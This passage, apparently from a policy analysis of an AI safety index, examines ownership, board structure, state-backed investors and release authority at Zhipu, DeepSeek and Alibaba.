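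These explanations cannot be told apart because the grading is confidential. The institute does not publish which panellists graded governance, how they weighted the four indicators, or whether they agreed. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Zhipu's average was between 1.0 and just under 1.3 in December and between zero and just under 0.7 in July, so it fell by anywhere from just over 0.3 to just under 1.3 points.

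If the institute released the individual grades without names, readers could at least see whether the panel agreed. Seven Fs for Zhipu would show that every grader saw no value in its governance evidence. Four Fs and three Ds would average 0.43 and also be published as an F, even though almost half the panel had found something to credit.

### What is one grade point worth?

The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so one extra point in governance raises it by about 0.17. For Zhipu, this would raise the overall score from 0.88 to about 1.05 and the grade from D- to D. The governance score is itself an average of panellists' grades, so it would rise by a full point if, for example, every panellist who graded the domain had given Zhipu one point more.

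A better entry on legal structure could in theory produce that gain. If panellists weighted the four indicators evenly, and the new entry raised their view of Zhipu's structure from an F to an A, the domain score would rise by one point, a quarter of the four points between those grades. Zhipu would then receive a D overall without writing a whistleblowing policy. An improvement from F to C would add only half a point to the domain score and 0.08 to the overall score, leaving Zhipu at 0.96, still a D-.

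The same extra point would take Alibaba from 0.87 to about 1.04, also a D. DeepSeek would rise from 0.47 to about 0.64 and still fail.

Governance explains only part of the decline in Zhipu's and DeepSeek's overall scores. Zhipu's score fell by 0.24 between the two editions, and the governance domain can account for between 0.05 and 0.22 of that. Risk Assessment, which covers model testing, accounts for at least 0.13, because Zhipu's average in that domain dropped from 1.50 to below 0.7. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, and governance can explain less than half of that.

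Alibaba's overall score fell by only 0.11. The drop in its governance grade lowered the total by between 0.05 and 0.17, so it could account for the whole decline if gains and losses in the other domains cancelled out.

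## Who decides at Zhipu, and what do its state-backed investors control?

Zhipu's stock exchange filings show fairly clearly who owns the company, but much less clearly who approves its models. The founders vote together with almost 30 percent of the shares, and two of them are chairman and chief executive. State-backed funds own roughly 13.5 percent, but they answer to several governments, and their special rights as early investors ended when Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

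### From Tsinghua to the stock exchange

Zhipu's registered English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. A team from Tsinghua University, including Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin, Zhang Peng and Wang Shaolan, founded the company in June 2019. The university is not named among the eight original shareholders. The largest was Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu controlled, with 49 percent. Tang held 22 percent, far more than anyone else held in their own name, and two outside investors together held just under 23 percent.

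Knowledge Atlas Technology issued its prospectus on 30 December 2025. Its shares began trading on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Both dates are well before the Index's evidence deadline of 3 June.

Foreign investors cannot take over Zhipu by buying shares, because it provides internet information services and Chinese rules cap foreign ownership of such businesses at 50 percent.

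### How the founders vote

Five of the founders (Liu, Tang, Li, Xu and Zhang) signed an agreement in April 2023 to act together as shareholders. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), an announcement of a share sale in July, gives the agreement's terms. Beijing Lianpai and two partnerships that hold shares for employees are also parties, so staff who own part of the company through these partnerships have no independent voice at shareholders' meetings.

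| Shareholder | Just before listing | 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting group | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| Legend Capital's funds | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Meituan | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Qiming Venture Partners' funds | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| All others | 53.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these percentages are calculated as if the holders kept the same number of shares. This is reasonable because Chinese law bars everyone who owned shares before the listing from selling for twelve months. The July sale would reduce the founders' share to 28.6 percent if buyers took all the new shares.

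Zhipu calls its founders, who hold 28.6 percent of the votes, its "Single Largest Group of Shareholders". Their stake is just below the 30 percent at which Hong Kong's listing rules generally treat a shareholder as controlling. Being below that threshold affects which disclosure rules apply more than it limits the founders' power. Directors are elected by a simple majority of votes cast, so the founders could elect them without other shareholders' support whenever turnout was below 57 percent. Mergers and changes to the company's articles need two-thirds, so the founders could block them whenever turnout was below about 86 percent.

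The founders have less weight on the board. etnet's *Company Information* lists nine directors, three of whom belong to the voting group: Liu, the chairman; Zhang Peng, the chief executive; and Li, a non-executive director. Even if all three agreed, they would need two more votes to win a contested decision. Liu, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan are the executive directors. The other non-executives are Wang Meng and Li Jiaqing, whom the venture capital firm Legend Capital nominated. Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Tang Ying are independent directors.

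The board can make very large decisions without going back to shareholders. At the annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders authorized it to issue new shares worth up to 20 percent of the existing total, and less than three weeks later it used that authority to approve a sale worth about HK$31.4 billion. A model release is more routine and would normally fall to the chief executive and his managers, though the board could overrule them. Zhang Peng is therefore the person most likely to decide on a release, and Liu the most likely to challenge him, but this is an inference from their jobs.

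Tang is not on the board, but investors treated him as one of the two people who mattered most. In 2024 and 2025, four investors lent Zhipu money that would convert into shares, and Liu and Tang both signed the agreements alongside the company. Tang may have considerable influence over research and releases that a list of directors would not show.

The founders could also disagree. Their agreement covers votes at shareholders' meetings, but Zhipu did not explain in its July summary whose view prevails if they are divided. A Shanghai listing might clarify this, because applicants there must identify their "actual controller" or explain why they have none. Chinese law uses that term for whoever can direct a company through investment, agreement or other arrangements. Zhipu's board proposed a Shanghai listing on 1 June 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS (02513)* (2026).

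### Which governments put money in?

Zhipu's state-backed investors do not form a single bloc. The table lists nine funds and companies that bought shares before Zhipu went public, grouped by the government that finances or sponsors them.

| Level | Investor | Paid to Zhipu (million yuan) | Stake, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | 200 | 1.4% |
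| Beijing | Zhongguancun Science City Phase II fund | 500 | 1.9% |
| Beijing | Daxing Industrial Fund | 300 | 1.1% |
| Beijing | Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | 200 | 1.0% |
| Tianjin | Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | 950 | 3.5% |
| Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | 500 | 1.9% |
| Shanghai | Pudong Zhihui Linghang fund | 500 | 1.9% |
| Hubei | Yangtze mobile communications fund | 90 | 0.5% |
| Xiamen | Junlian Jinfan | 50 | 0.4% |

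Central government money accounts for 1.4 percent of Zhipu, Beijing's funds for 4.0 percent, and funds from other places for 8.1 percent, which totals about 13.5 percent. These are estimates based on the funds' known purchases. The true total is probably higher because some state money sits inside private funds. For example, the Kunshan city government has a 30 percent stake in one of Qiming's two funds. But even twice the estimated total would be less than the founders' share.

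The table also leaves out Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Prosperity7 paid 213 million yuan for a stake that is now about 1.1 percent.

Legend Capital, a private firm, manages the first and last funds in the table, but most of the money in both came from state investors. The National Social Security Fund Council, which manages a national pension reserve, supplied 98 percent of the money in the first fund, and a Xiamen state investor supplied 70 percent of the money in the last. In a limited partnership of this kind, the manager usually makes the decisions and the main investors stay passive. Legend Capital, rather than the state investors, therefore probably casts the votes on about 1.8 of the 13.5 percentage points.

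The local governments also have different interests. Tianjin's fund invested 950 million yuan in December 2024, two months after Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary with the same amount of registered capital. Beijing's Daxing district fund invested 300 million yuan that month, and Zhipu had recently given a new Beijing subsidiary the same amount in registered capital. The matching sums suggest that local governments wanted Zhipu to spend their money locally. A city that invests to attract jobs and computing centers has little obvious reason to interfere with a model's release, and some reason to want it to happen quickly.

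### What can a minority state investor do?

State-backed investors had much more leverage before the listing than after it. Zhipu gave its early investors the right to nominate directors, receive information, and buy shares in later rounds to avoid dilution. They could also require a buyback of their shares in some circumstances. They approved the annual budget for spending the money they had invested, which gave them some influence over research plans.

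The investors gave up these rights in a June 2025 agreement. Their buyback rights ended just before Zhipu applied to list, and would have returned if the application had failed or taken more than a year. The remaining special rights ended immediately before trading began. So it is unlikely that any of them still has a contractual veto or a golden share, a small state stake with special powers. An investor's nominee can stay on as a director, as Li Jiaqing has, but the investor is no longer guaranteed a seat.

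The funds keep the ordinary rights of shareholders. Under Chinese company law, holders of 1 percent of a company's shares can put proposals to a shareholders' meeting, and holders of 10 percent can request an extraordinary meeting. Most of the funds could make a proposal alone, and together they could request a meeting. They could try to replace directors who ignored a safety problem, but they would need support from many other shareholders, and the process would take weeks, which is too slow to stop the publication of model weights.

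The nine investors probably had more influence through their funding than through their votes. They supplied about 3.3 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before listing, or 39 percent, and 63 percent of the last private round, completed in May 2025. Zhipu badly needed the money, because it lost almost 3.0 billion yuan in 2024 and 4.7 billion in 2025, when its revenue was only 724 million, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. It would have been hard for Zhipu to refuse a request from several state investors during that period, even though none of them owned more than a few percent of the company.

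Raising money on the stock market has since weakened that leverage. Zhipu raised about HK$4.9 billion from its listing and had spent over 93 percent of it by the end of June 2026. In July it agreed to a share sale worth more than eight times what the nine state-backed investors had put in. The new shares were priced at HK$1,588, almost 14 times the listing price of HK$116.20. Public investors can now put more pressure on the company, and those who paid such a price will expect rapid growth. The Index's structure indicator is meant to detect this kind of commercial pressure.

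The planned Shanghai listing could restore some state influence because Zhipu needs approval from Chinese authorities to raise the money, whether or not they own shares. The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* puts the fundraising target at 15 billion yuan.

Governments can also influence a company as customers. A large public buyer could insist on safeguards or early delivery without owning shares. In 2025, 73.7 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds, which suits public bodies and state-owned companies with sensitive data. Zhipu also promotes what it calls "sovereign AI" abroad, supplying models as national infrastructure. But it breaks down its revenue by product and deployment method, so the figures do not show how much comes from state customers.

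### The US Entity List

The United States put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List on 16 January 2025. Suppliers need a US licence to sell listed companies goods and technology that fall under American export rules, including advanced chips. The Commerce Department said it listed the companies because their AI research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

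The designation is evidence of how the US government views Zhipu's work, but it is weak evidence of who runs the company. The stated reason concerned the use of Zhipu's research, and both private and state-backed companies can choose whether to do military research. The designation also did not cover the whole group. Zhipu told investors that the restrictions did not apply to legally separate subsidiaries that were not on the list, although it adopted export-control procedures for all of them.

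The designation may have made domestic support more valuable. Zhuhai Huafa agreed to lend Zhipu 100 million yuan ten days later and another 400 million in March, all of which became shares. This timing does not show that the designation caused the loans, since Beijing and Tianjin had already invested heavily in the month before the designation. Zhipu has adapted its GLM-5 model to run on Chinese chips, and reported that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. It therefore depends on whoever can provide chips and data centers, which in China often involves local governments.

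### Can the Safety Center stop a release?

Zhipu's answers to the institute's 2026 survey are the best public evidence on its safety staff. The Safety Center works on preventing jailbreaks and builds controls for the online service and classifiers that detect unsafe content. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research, such as how to keep very capable systems under human control. It said it has an internal plan for this problem but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are uncertain.

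In its answers, Zhipu did not identify anyone who can delay or stop a release, but the Future of Life Institute did not ask who could. The institute asked for the names, subjects and size of safety teams, and its closest question on authority concerned emergencies after a model is in use.

Zhipu gave its strongest answers on those emergencies. It claimed all five of the measures that the institute listed:

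- It can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities.
- It has held at least one full emergency drill in the past year.
- It has a written response plan, with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock.
- It has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks.

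The incident commander is the only role in Zhipu's answers that comes close to having decision authority. If the answers are accurate, this person can withdraw a model from Zhipu's online service at short notice. But the survey doesn't include the person's name or position in the company, or establish whether they could act against the wishes of Zhang or Liu.

The commander can probably act alone only on Zhipu's own servers. Cloud services brought in 26.3 percent of the company's revenue in 2025. Most of the rest came from models running on customers' equipment, where a rollback may need the customer's cooperation. A rollback cannot affect weights that Zhipu has already published.

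Zhipu's answer about regulators is more relevant to the period before a release. The company said it has a written policy of promptly notifying the authorities if tests show that a model exceeds its risk limit for deployment, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI, which received a much better grade, answered that it has no such requirement.

The answer also implies that Zhipu has an internal threshold for unacceptable risk, since otherwise nothing would trigger the policy. But Zhipu has not published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies or who decides that a model has crossed it. The policy does suggest that regulators, who have legal powers to act on such information, would be among the first outsiders to hear about a dangerous model.

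An independent organization is unlikely to discover such a model first, because Zhipu commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its leading model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported some outside testing. It isn't certain which model the answer to the institute's survey covers, because the survey still listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's most capable model after the company had released GLM-5.

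### What the panel could have read

The institute could have written a much fuller entry on Zhipu from documents that were public before its deadline. These included the prospectus and the corporate governance report in Knowledge Atlas Technology's annual report for 2025, which appeared in April.

| Subject | Index entry, Summer 2026 | Public information by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | "For-profit company" | Joint stock company listed in Hong Kong |
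| Owners | None | Founders, state-backed funds, Legend Capital, Meituan and others |
| Investors' special rights | None | Director nominations and buybacks, both ended by the listing |
| Board oversight | "Not applicable" | Nine directors, including three independent ones |
| Audit | "Not applicable" | An audit committee, which Hong Kong requires of listed companies |

The institute was willing to use this type of source, since it took Alibaba's code of ethics from a stock exchange filing. But the audit entry would have needed a caveat, because audit committees in Hong Kong oversee financial reporting and internal controls, and the listing rules do not require them to review an AI model before its release.

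A fuller entry might not have improved Zhipu's F for governance. The founders' votes give them some protection from other shareholders, so they could probably accept a costly delay. But their agreement only commits them to vote together, and they could just as easily use those votes to defend a rushed release.

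## Who decides at DeepSeek, and what is its link to High-Flyer?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, controls nearly all the votes. He owned 67.4 percent of the company in November 2026, and he also votes the shares that most other investors hold through partnerships he manages. High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded, paid for DeepSeek's early work but is not among its known registered shareholders.

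### The shareholders

DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no annual report. Its operating company in Hangzhou must still file its shareholders' names with a government register, which commercial data services copy and journalists consult.

Until late April 2026, Liang held 1 percent in his own name, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99 percent. He then subscribed for new shares, raising his direct holding to 34 percent. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* put his voting power at 100 percent, so he must also have controlled Cheng'en's votes. Outside investors joined in two funding rounds, which appeared on the register in July and November.

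| Registered holder | Early April 2026 | Late April | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | none | none | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | none | none | none | 17.3% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | none | none | 0.3% | 0.2% |
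| Not identified | none | none | none | 0.2% |
| Liang's total economic stake | 84.3% | 89.5% | 81.7% | 67.4% |

东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) gives the July figures for the two new holders, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives Chengyan's stake. Several of the other figures are calculations from DeepSeek's registered capital, assuming that existing holders neither bought nor sold.

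The 84.29 percent that many outlets gave as Liang's total stake after the April change fits the earlier ownership structure. If he owned 84.29 percent in total when he held only 1 percent directly, he must have owned about 84 percent of Cheng'en, and the April purchase would have raised his total to about 89.5 percent. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal story citing unnamed sources, says he held nearly 90 percent before the first round. The same calculation gives the 81.65 and 67.4 percent that The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) took from registry filings for June and November.

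Liang's votes exceed his economic stake because he controls the managing partner of both Chengli and Chengyan. He owns 99 percent of that firm, Hangzhou Chengce, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent when 31 investors joined in November. Chengce remained the manager, so Liang now votes 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through it.

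Liang votes about 99.6 percent of DeepSeek's shares if he still controls Cheng'en, which the later filings don't contradict. He can win any ordinary shareholder vote alone, whereas Zhipu's founders need other shareholders to agree with them or not vote.

### Is DeepSeek owned by High-Flyer?

High-Flyer is not among DeepSeek's known direct shareholders, so news stories that call it DeepSeek's parent company or owner, as they often do, are wrong unless it holds a stake indirectly. Owners other than Liang hold about 16 percent of Cheng'en, and accounts of the register do not name them. Even if a High-Flyer company held that entire share, it would have an economic interest of less than 8 percent in DeepSeek and would not control it.

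DeepSeek and High-Flyer are better described as separate firms with the same founder. Liang started High-Flyer, a hedge fund, with two university classmates, and in 2023 he set up DeepSeek as an offshoot of its AI research unit. He financed DeepSeek through High-Flyer until early 2026, according to *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO*, a September Reuters story in The Standard.

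The firms also shared equipment. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes running a cluster of that size. DeepSeek therefore had a large computer, experienced engineers and a patient investor before it had a well-known product.

High-Flyer's other managers and the clients whose money it invests have no visible legal way to stop a DeepSeek release. But while High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek, a bad year in the markets could have forced DeepSeek to cut its research. DeepSeek probably depends less on High-Flyer now, because outside investors have since put in roughly 136 billion yuan, and Liang reportedly added 20 billion of his own in the first round.

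### Money without votes

Investors in both rounds reportedly accepted unusual terms. Those who entered through the first partnership receive financial information and priority in later rounds, but they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* attributes these terms to the US technology site The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them. The register supports the report that investors lack votes, since it shows that they invested through partnerships managed by Liang's firm. 郑 reports that second-round investors have no votes either.

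DeepSeek could impose these terms because more investors wanted to join than it would accept. It vetted the people behind each fund and rejected at least one sought-after backer, according to unnamed sources quoted in the STAR Market Daily article *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). Some investors asked for better terms and learned that they could not negotiate. They also received little information about the company.

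Shareholders therefore have no formal way to force Liang to put profit ahead of safety, but they can still press him informally. Some first-round investors urged DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint, and the company was expanding its work on AI agents, which could bring in revenue. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan in each round. If DeepSeek wants more money or business from its backers, it has reasons to listen even to those who cannot vote.

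Employees are another source of commercial pressure. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that DeepSeek raised money mainly to keep its researchers, after rivals including ByteDance and Xiaomi hired some of them away. Staff share options help more with recruiting when an outside valuation gives them a price. If this is right, the people DeepSeek most needs to keep have a financial interest in its growth and eventual listing.

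### Can anyone overrule Liang?

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek has an independent board. Chinese law does not require an unlisted company of this type to have independent directors, and a small one can have a single director instead of a board. CIW reports that the private investors in the first funding round received no board seats, citing a Beijing investor quoted in the South China Morning Post.

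DeepSeek's legal representative is Pei Tian, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, which used register data from November. A legal representative is a director or manager who carries out the company's business and can sign for the company and bind it. Pei may therefore be the one who signs documents connected with a release, but a shareholder with nearly all the votes could replace Pei.

A lot therefore depends on one person's judgement. Liang could delay a model for months on safety grounds without persuading investors or fellow directors. A researcher who thought he was releasing one too early would have no known body above him to appeal to. DeepSeek also hasn't published any rule about who would decide in his absence.

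A stock market listing would change some of this, because companies listed in Shanghai must fill at least a third of their board with independent directors. 刘 reports that DeepSeek has taken two steps towards a possible listing. It hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare for one, and in late September Yan Wentao, a former venture capitalist, became its first chief financial officer. The article presents the timetable, with an application by the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027, as market talk.

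The timing of the listing is now less certain. *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed in November a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed sources, that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause new listings. Even if the listing goes ahead, independent directors would advise and scrutinise Liang rather than rival his power, because he would probably still have enough votes to choose most of the board.

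### How Liang has used his control

Liang rarely speaks in public, so two interviews he gave to Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, are among the best evidence of how he thinks. In 2023 he said venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, which did not suit a company that put research first. In 2024 he said DeepSeek had no short-term plan to raise money, and that its real constraint was access to advanced chips.

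Liang also said that researchers with an idea could use the computing cluster without asking for approval, and he credited one of DeepSeek's main technical advances to a young researcher's personal interest. This suggests that he delegates much of the research. It is weaker evidence about who decides on releases, which have far greater consequences than experiments and which he described in less detail.

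Liang told Waves that DeepSeek would not stop publishing its model weights. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing quickly, and he saw open release as part of a culture that attracts talented people. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that he also told investors, before the first funding round in 2026, that he planned to keep building open models. He promised them that he would put fundamental research and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, ahead of short-term profit.

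According to HK01, people close to Liang told The Information that one reason for the five-year ban on selling was that he wanted backers who would not look for a quick profit, so that DeepSeek could keep its models open.

DeepSeek has kept releasing model weights since its first models, including V4's in April 2026. But Liang began accepting outside money within about two years of the second interview, where he had refused it, and he is preparing for a listing after saying he was in no hurry for one. These changes are understandable, since training costs and salaries had risen. They still show that DeepSeek's policies last only as long as Liang supports them, and the same would be true of any private promise to delay a dangerous model.

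### What does the state own?

China's National AI Industry Investment Fund is the only outside investor known to hold DeepSeek shares directly. It paid about 980 million yuan in the first round for a stake of roughly 0.28 percent. Unlike the other outside investors, it reportedly kept its voting rights and can sell within five years. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that the fund had at one point planned a much larger role, as the round's lead investor.

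CIW concludes from its special treatment that the state directly influences DeepSeek's choice of models, its licensing and its foreign deals. That goes much further than the evidence. A holder of 0.28 percent cannot outvote Liang, and the register shows no board seat or veto for the fund.

However, DeepSeek's articles of association could contain special rights. The company has not published the articles, so outsiders cannot rule out a golden share. It filed a new version on 24 November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). Even an ordinary direct stake has some value to the state, because Chinese law lets shareholders in a company of this type inspect its minutes and financial reports.

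The fund may have bought more shares in the second round. DeepSeek issued slightly more new capital in November than Chengyan received. The difference, about 0.16 percent of the company, would have been worth roughly 1 billion yuan at the reported valuation. If the fund bought all of it, its stake would be about 0.4 percent.

State-linked companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities, put much more money into that round than the fund had put into the first. 刘 relays media reports that state capital supplied 27 percent of the total, which amounts to about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek, well below the state-backed share of Zhipu. These investors bought in through Chengyan and have no votes.

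DeepSeek did not relax this structure for every state investor. An anonymous source told 杨 that one state investor, which has a policy of not investing through such vehicles, stayed out of the second round. If the account is accurate, Liang could do without state money that came with a demand for direct ownership.

### Reported official pressure

Officials can also influence DeepSeek without owning any of it. The evidence for this varies a good deal in strength.

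Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, and had not appeared in public again by April 2026, according to CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek*. The meeting shows that the government considered him important, but other business leaders attended too, and no public account suggests that he received instructions about a model.

Reports of travel limits are more specific but rely on unnamed sources. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding some of their passports. If true, this is further evidence that the two firms share management functions. It would also mean that the authorities, or managers anxious to satisfy them, treat DeepSeek's researchers as a national asset, though it would not show that officials approve releases.

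In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training reportedly ran into persistent technical problems, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. On this account, official encouragement helped delay the model's release, though for industrial reasons rather than safety. DeepSeek was apparently still free to switch back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips did not work well enough.

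According to 陳's *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, DeepSeek later worked closely with Huawei on V4 and gave Huawei early access to the model, while Nvidia and AMD had none. This fits the earlier report of pressure, but DeepSeek also had a commercial motive, because US export controls had made the best Nvidia chips hard to get.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has made the strongest accusations. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), it claimed that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, alters its answers to suit the Party, and probably copied abilities from American models. It also called the company a threat to US national security.

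Outsiders can test some of these claims more easily than others. Anyone can ask DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen Square and see that it censors political subjects, as Chinese rules require. The China Mobile claim drew on the security firm Feroot's analysis of code in DeepSeek's login page. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that researchers had not seen data moving to China Mobile in tests from North America, but could not rule out that other users' data was sent there. China's foreign ministry said that month that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally.

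China Mobile has since invested indirectly in DeepSeek and holds about 1.3 percent of its economic value. The investment came more than a year after the committee's report and gives China Mobile no votes, so it does little to confirm the allegation about data. In its main claims, the committee does not identify any official who can order or stop a release.

### Who checks a model before release?

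Very little public evidence answers this question, and the Index's grading sheets name no safety team or responsible leader at DeepSeek.

At least some people at DeepSeek work on safety. The company's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025 with Liang as the corresponding author, included a safety statement and test results. The researchers rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that safety improved when they added a separate system to catch risky requests and answers. They also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content, such as instructions for making explosives.

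The paper is good evidence that DeepSeek can test a model and report unflattering results, but it does little to show that R1 was reviewed before release. DeepSeek had published R1's weights in January, eight months earlier, and the paper does not name anyone who approved that decision. The added risk-control system protects only services that use it.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher who has become one of DeepSeek's few public representatives, has warned that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that developers need to identify and manage the risks, according to CafeF. But his known role is in research, and there is no public evidence that he has authority over releases.

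DeepSeek listed 270 research and engineering staff in its V4 paper, up from 212 the previous December. In a company that small, a researcher with a serious concern could probably take it straight to Liang. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done so, or whether he has ever held back a model as a result.

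## Who decides at Alibaba, a listed group with an AI lab inside it?

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, probably has the final say over releases of its Qwen models. In March 2026 he took charge of the business group that contains the Qwen lab, and in June he took direct charge of the unit that builds the models. Most of the directors above him are independent, but a private body of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, could end their majority without a shareholder vote.

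### From the Cayman Islands to Hangzhou

People who buy Alibaba shares own part of Alibaba Group Holding Limited, a Cayman Islands company that files reports in Hong Kong and the United States (Alibaba, *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, 2026). According to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company listed in New York in September 2014 and in Hong Kong in November 2019, and it made Hong Kong a second primary listing in August 2024. In New York, investors trade American depositary shares, each representing eight ordinary shares.

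The Cayman parent is a holding company whose subsidiaries hold most of the group's assets and collect most of the revenue. The cap on foreign ownership that covers Zhipu's internet services also applies to some of Alibaba's Chinese businesses, so Alibaba keeps their licences in variable interest entities (VIEs), Chinese companies that it controls by contract without owning their shares. The shares belong to Chinese citizens or to firms that Chinese citizens control.

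Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., which helps to operate the cloud business, is one of these entities. Hangzhou Zhenxi Investment Management owns 99 percent of it, and Hangzhou Yunyi Network Technology owns the other 1 percent. Investors who hold Alibaba's New York or Hong Kong shares own none of it. Alibaba warns them that the owners on paper might break the contracts or have conflicting interests, and that regulators could challenge the arrangement. These risks threaten investors' claim on the business more than they limit its managers.

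### Ten directors and eighteen partners

Every Alibaba share carries one vote, but shareholders have little say over who stands for the board. The Alibaba Partnership has the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors, and a committee of independent directors nominates the rest. Shareholders then vote on each nominee. If they reject a Partnership nominee, the Partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting.

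In May 2026 the board had ten members. Six were independent, and the Partnership had nominated the other four: Joe Tsai, the chairman; Wu; Michael Evans, the president; and Maggie Wu, a former chief financial officer. The Partnership could end the independent majority by using its full right to add three directors without shareholders' approval, which would give it seven of thirteen seats.

Shareholders would find it very hard to change the arrangement. Removing the nomination right takes 95 percent of the votes present at a meeting, so holders of slightly more than 5 percent of those votes could block it. Calling an extraordinary meeting takes a third of all votes, and the shareholders who call one can't propose electing or removing directors. The Hong Kong exchange normally requires companies to let holders of 10 percent call a meeting, but it gave Alibaba a waiver.

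No shareholder has close to a controlling stake. BlackRock reported an interest of 5.1 percent. JPMorgan and Citigroup reported 7.9 and 5.3 percent, but held much of that as agents for lending shares. All ten directors together had about 1.8 percent, including share options and awards. Unlike Liang, who controls DeepSeek through his votes, Alibaba's managers need very few votes to control the company because they control nominations to the board.

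The Partnership had 18 members in May, each with one vote. A committee of five proposes its board nominees. The committee's members are Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder; Tsai; Eddie Wu; Fan Jiang, who runs the e-commerce business; and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer. The nominees then need approval from a simple majority of the partners, so ten partners could decide who fills most of the board.

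This makes the Partnership a strong defence against shareholders but probably a weak check on Eddie Wu. He helps choose candidates for the board that oversees him, and 14 of the other 17 partners hold management posts in the group he runs. Ma and Tsai are better placed to oppose him because they sit on the committee without having to win elections.

Like Anthropic's trust, the Partnership lets people other than shareholders choose directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the partners have a financial interest in the company, because Alibaba reserves part of its management bonus pool for the Partnership and bases that pool on operating profit. The partners' stated duty is to promote Alibaba's mission of making it "easy to do business anywhere". They could protect Wu from investors who objected to a costly delay, but that duty doesn't require them to do so for the sake of safety.

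### Does a board committee cover AI risk?

The board has committees for audit, pay, nominations, sustainability, capital management, and compliance and risk. Alibaba does not explicitly assign AI risk to any of them in its summaries of their duties.

AI risk most likely falls to the Compliance and Risk Committee, which evaluates the group's main risks. Alibaba lists the development and use of AI among them. Three of the committee's four members are independent, the fourth is Evans, and Wu does not sit on it. Below it, a committee of senior managers designs the risk system, and a working group that includes risk managers from the businesses carries it out. A warning about a Qwen model could therefore reach independent directors, at least on paper. The Compliance and Risk Committee also advises on linking the pay of subsidiaries' chief executives to how well they manage risk.

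The Sustainability Committee covers environmental, social and governance risks, which could include harm from AI. It met once in the year to March 2026, to review Alibaba's sustainability goals, work plan and report.

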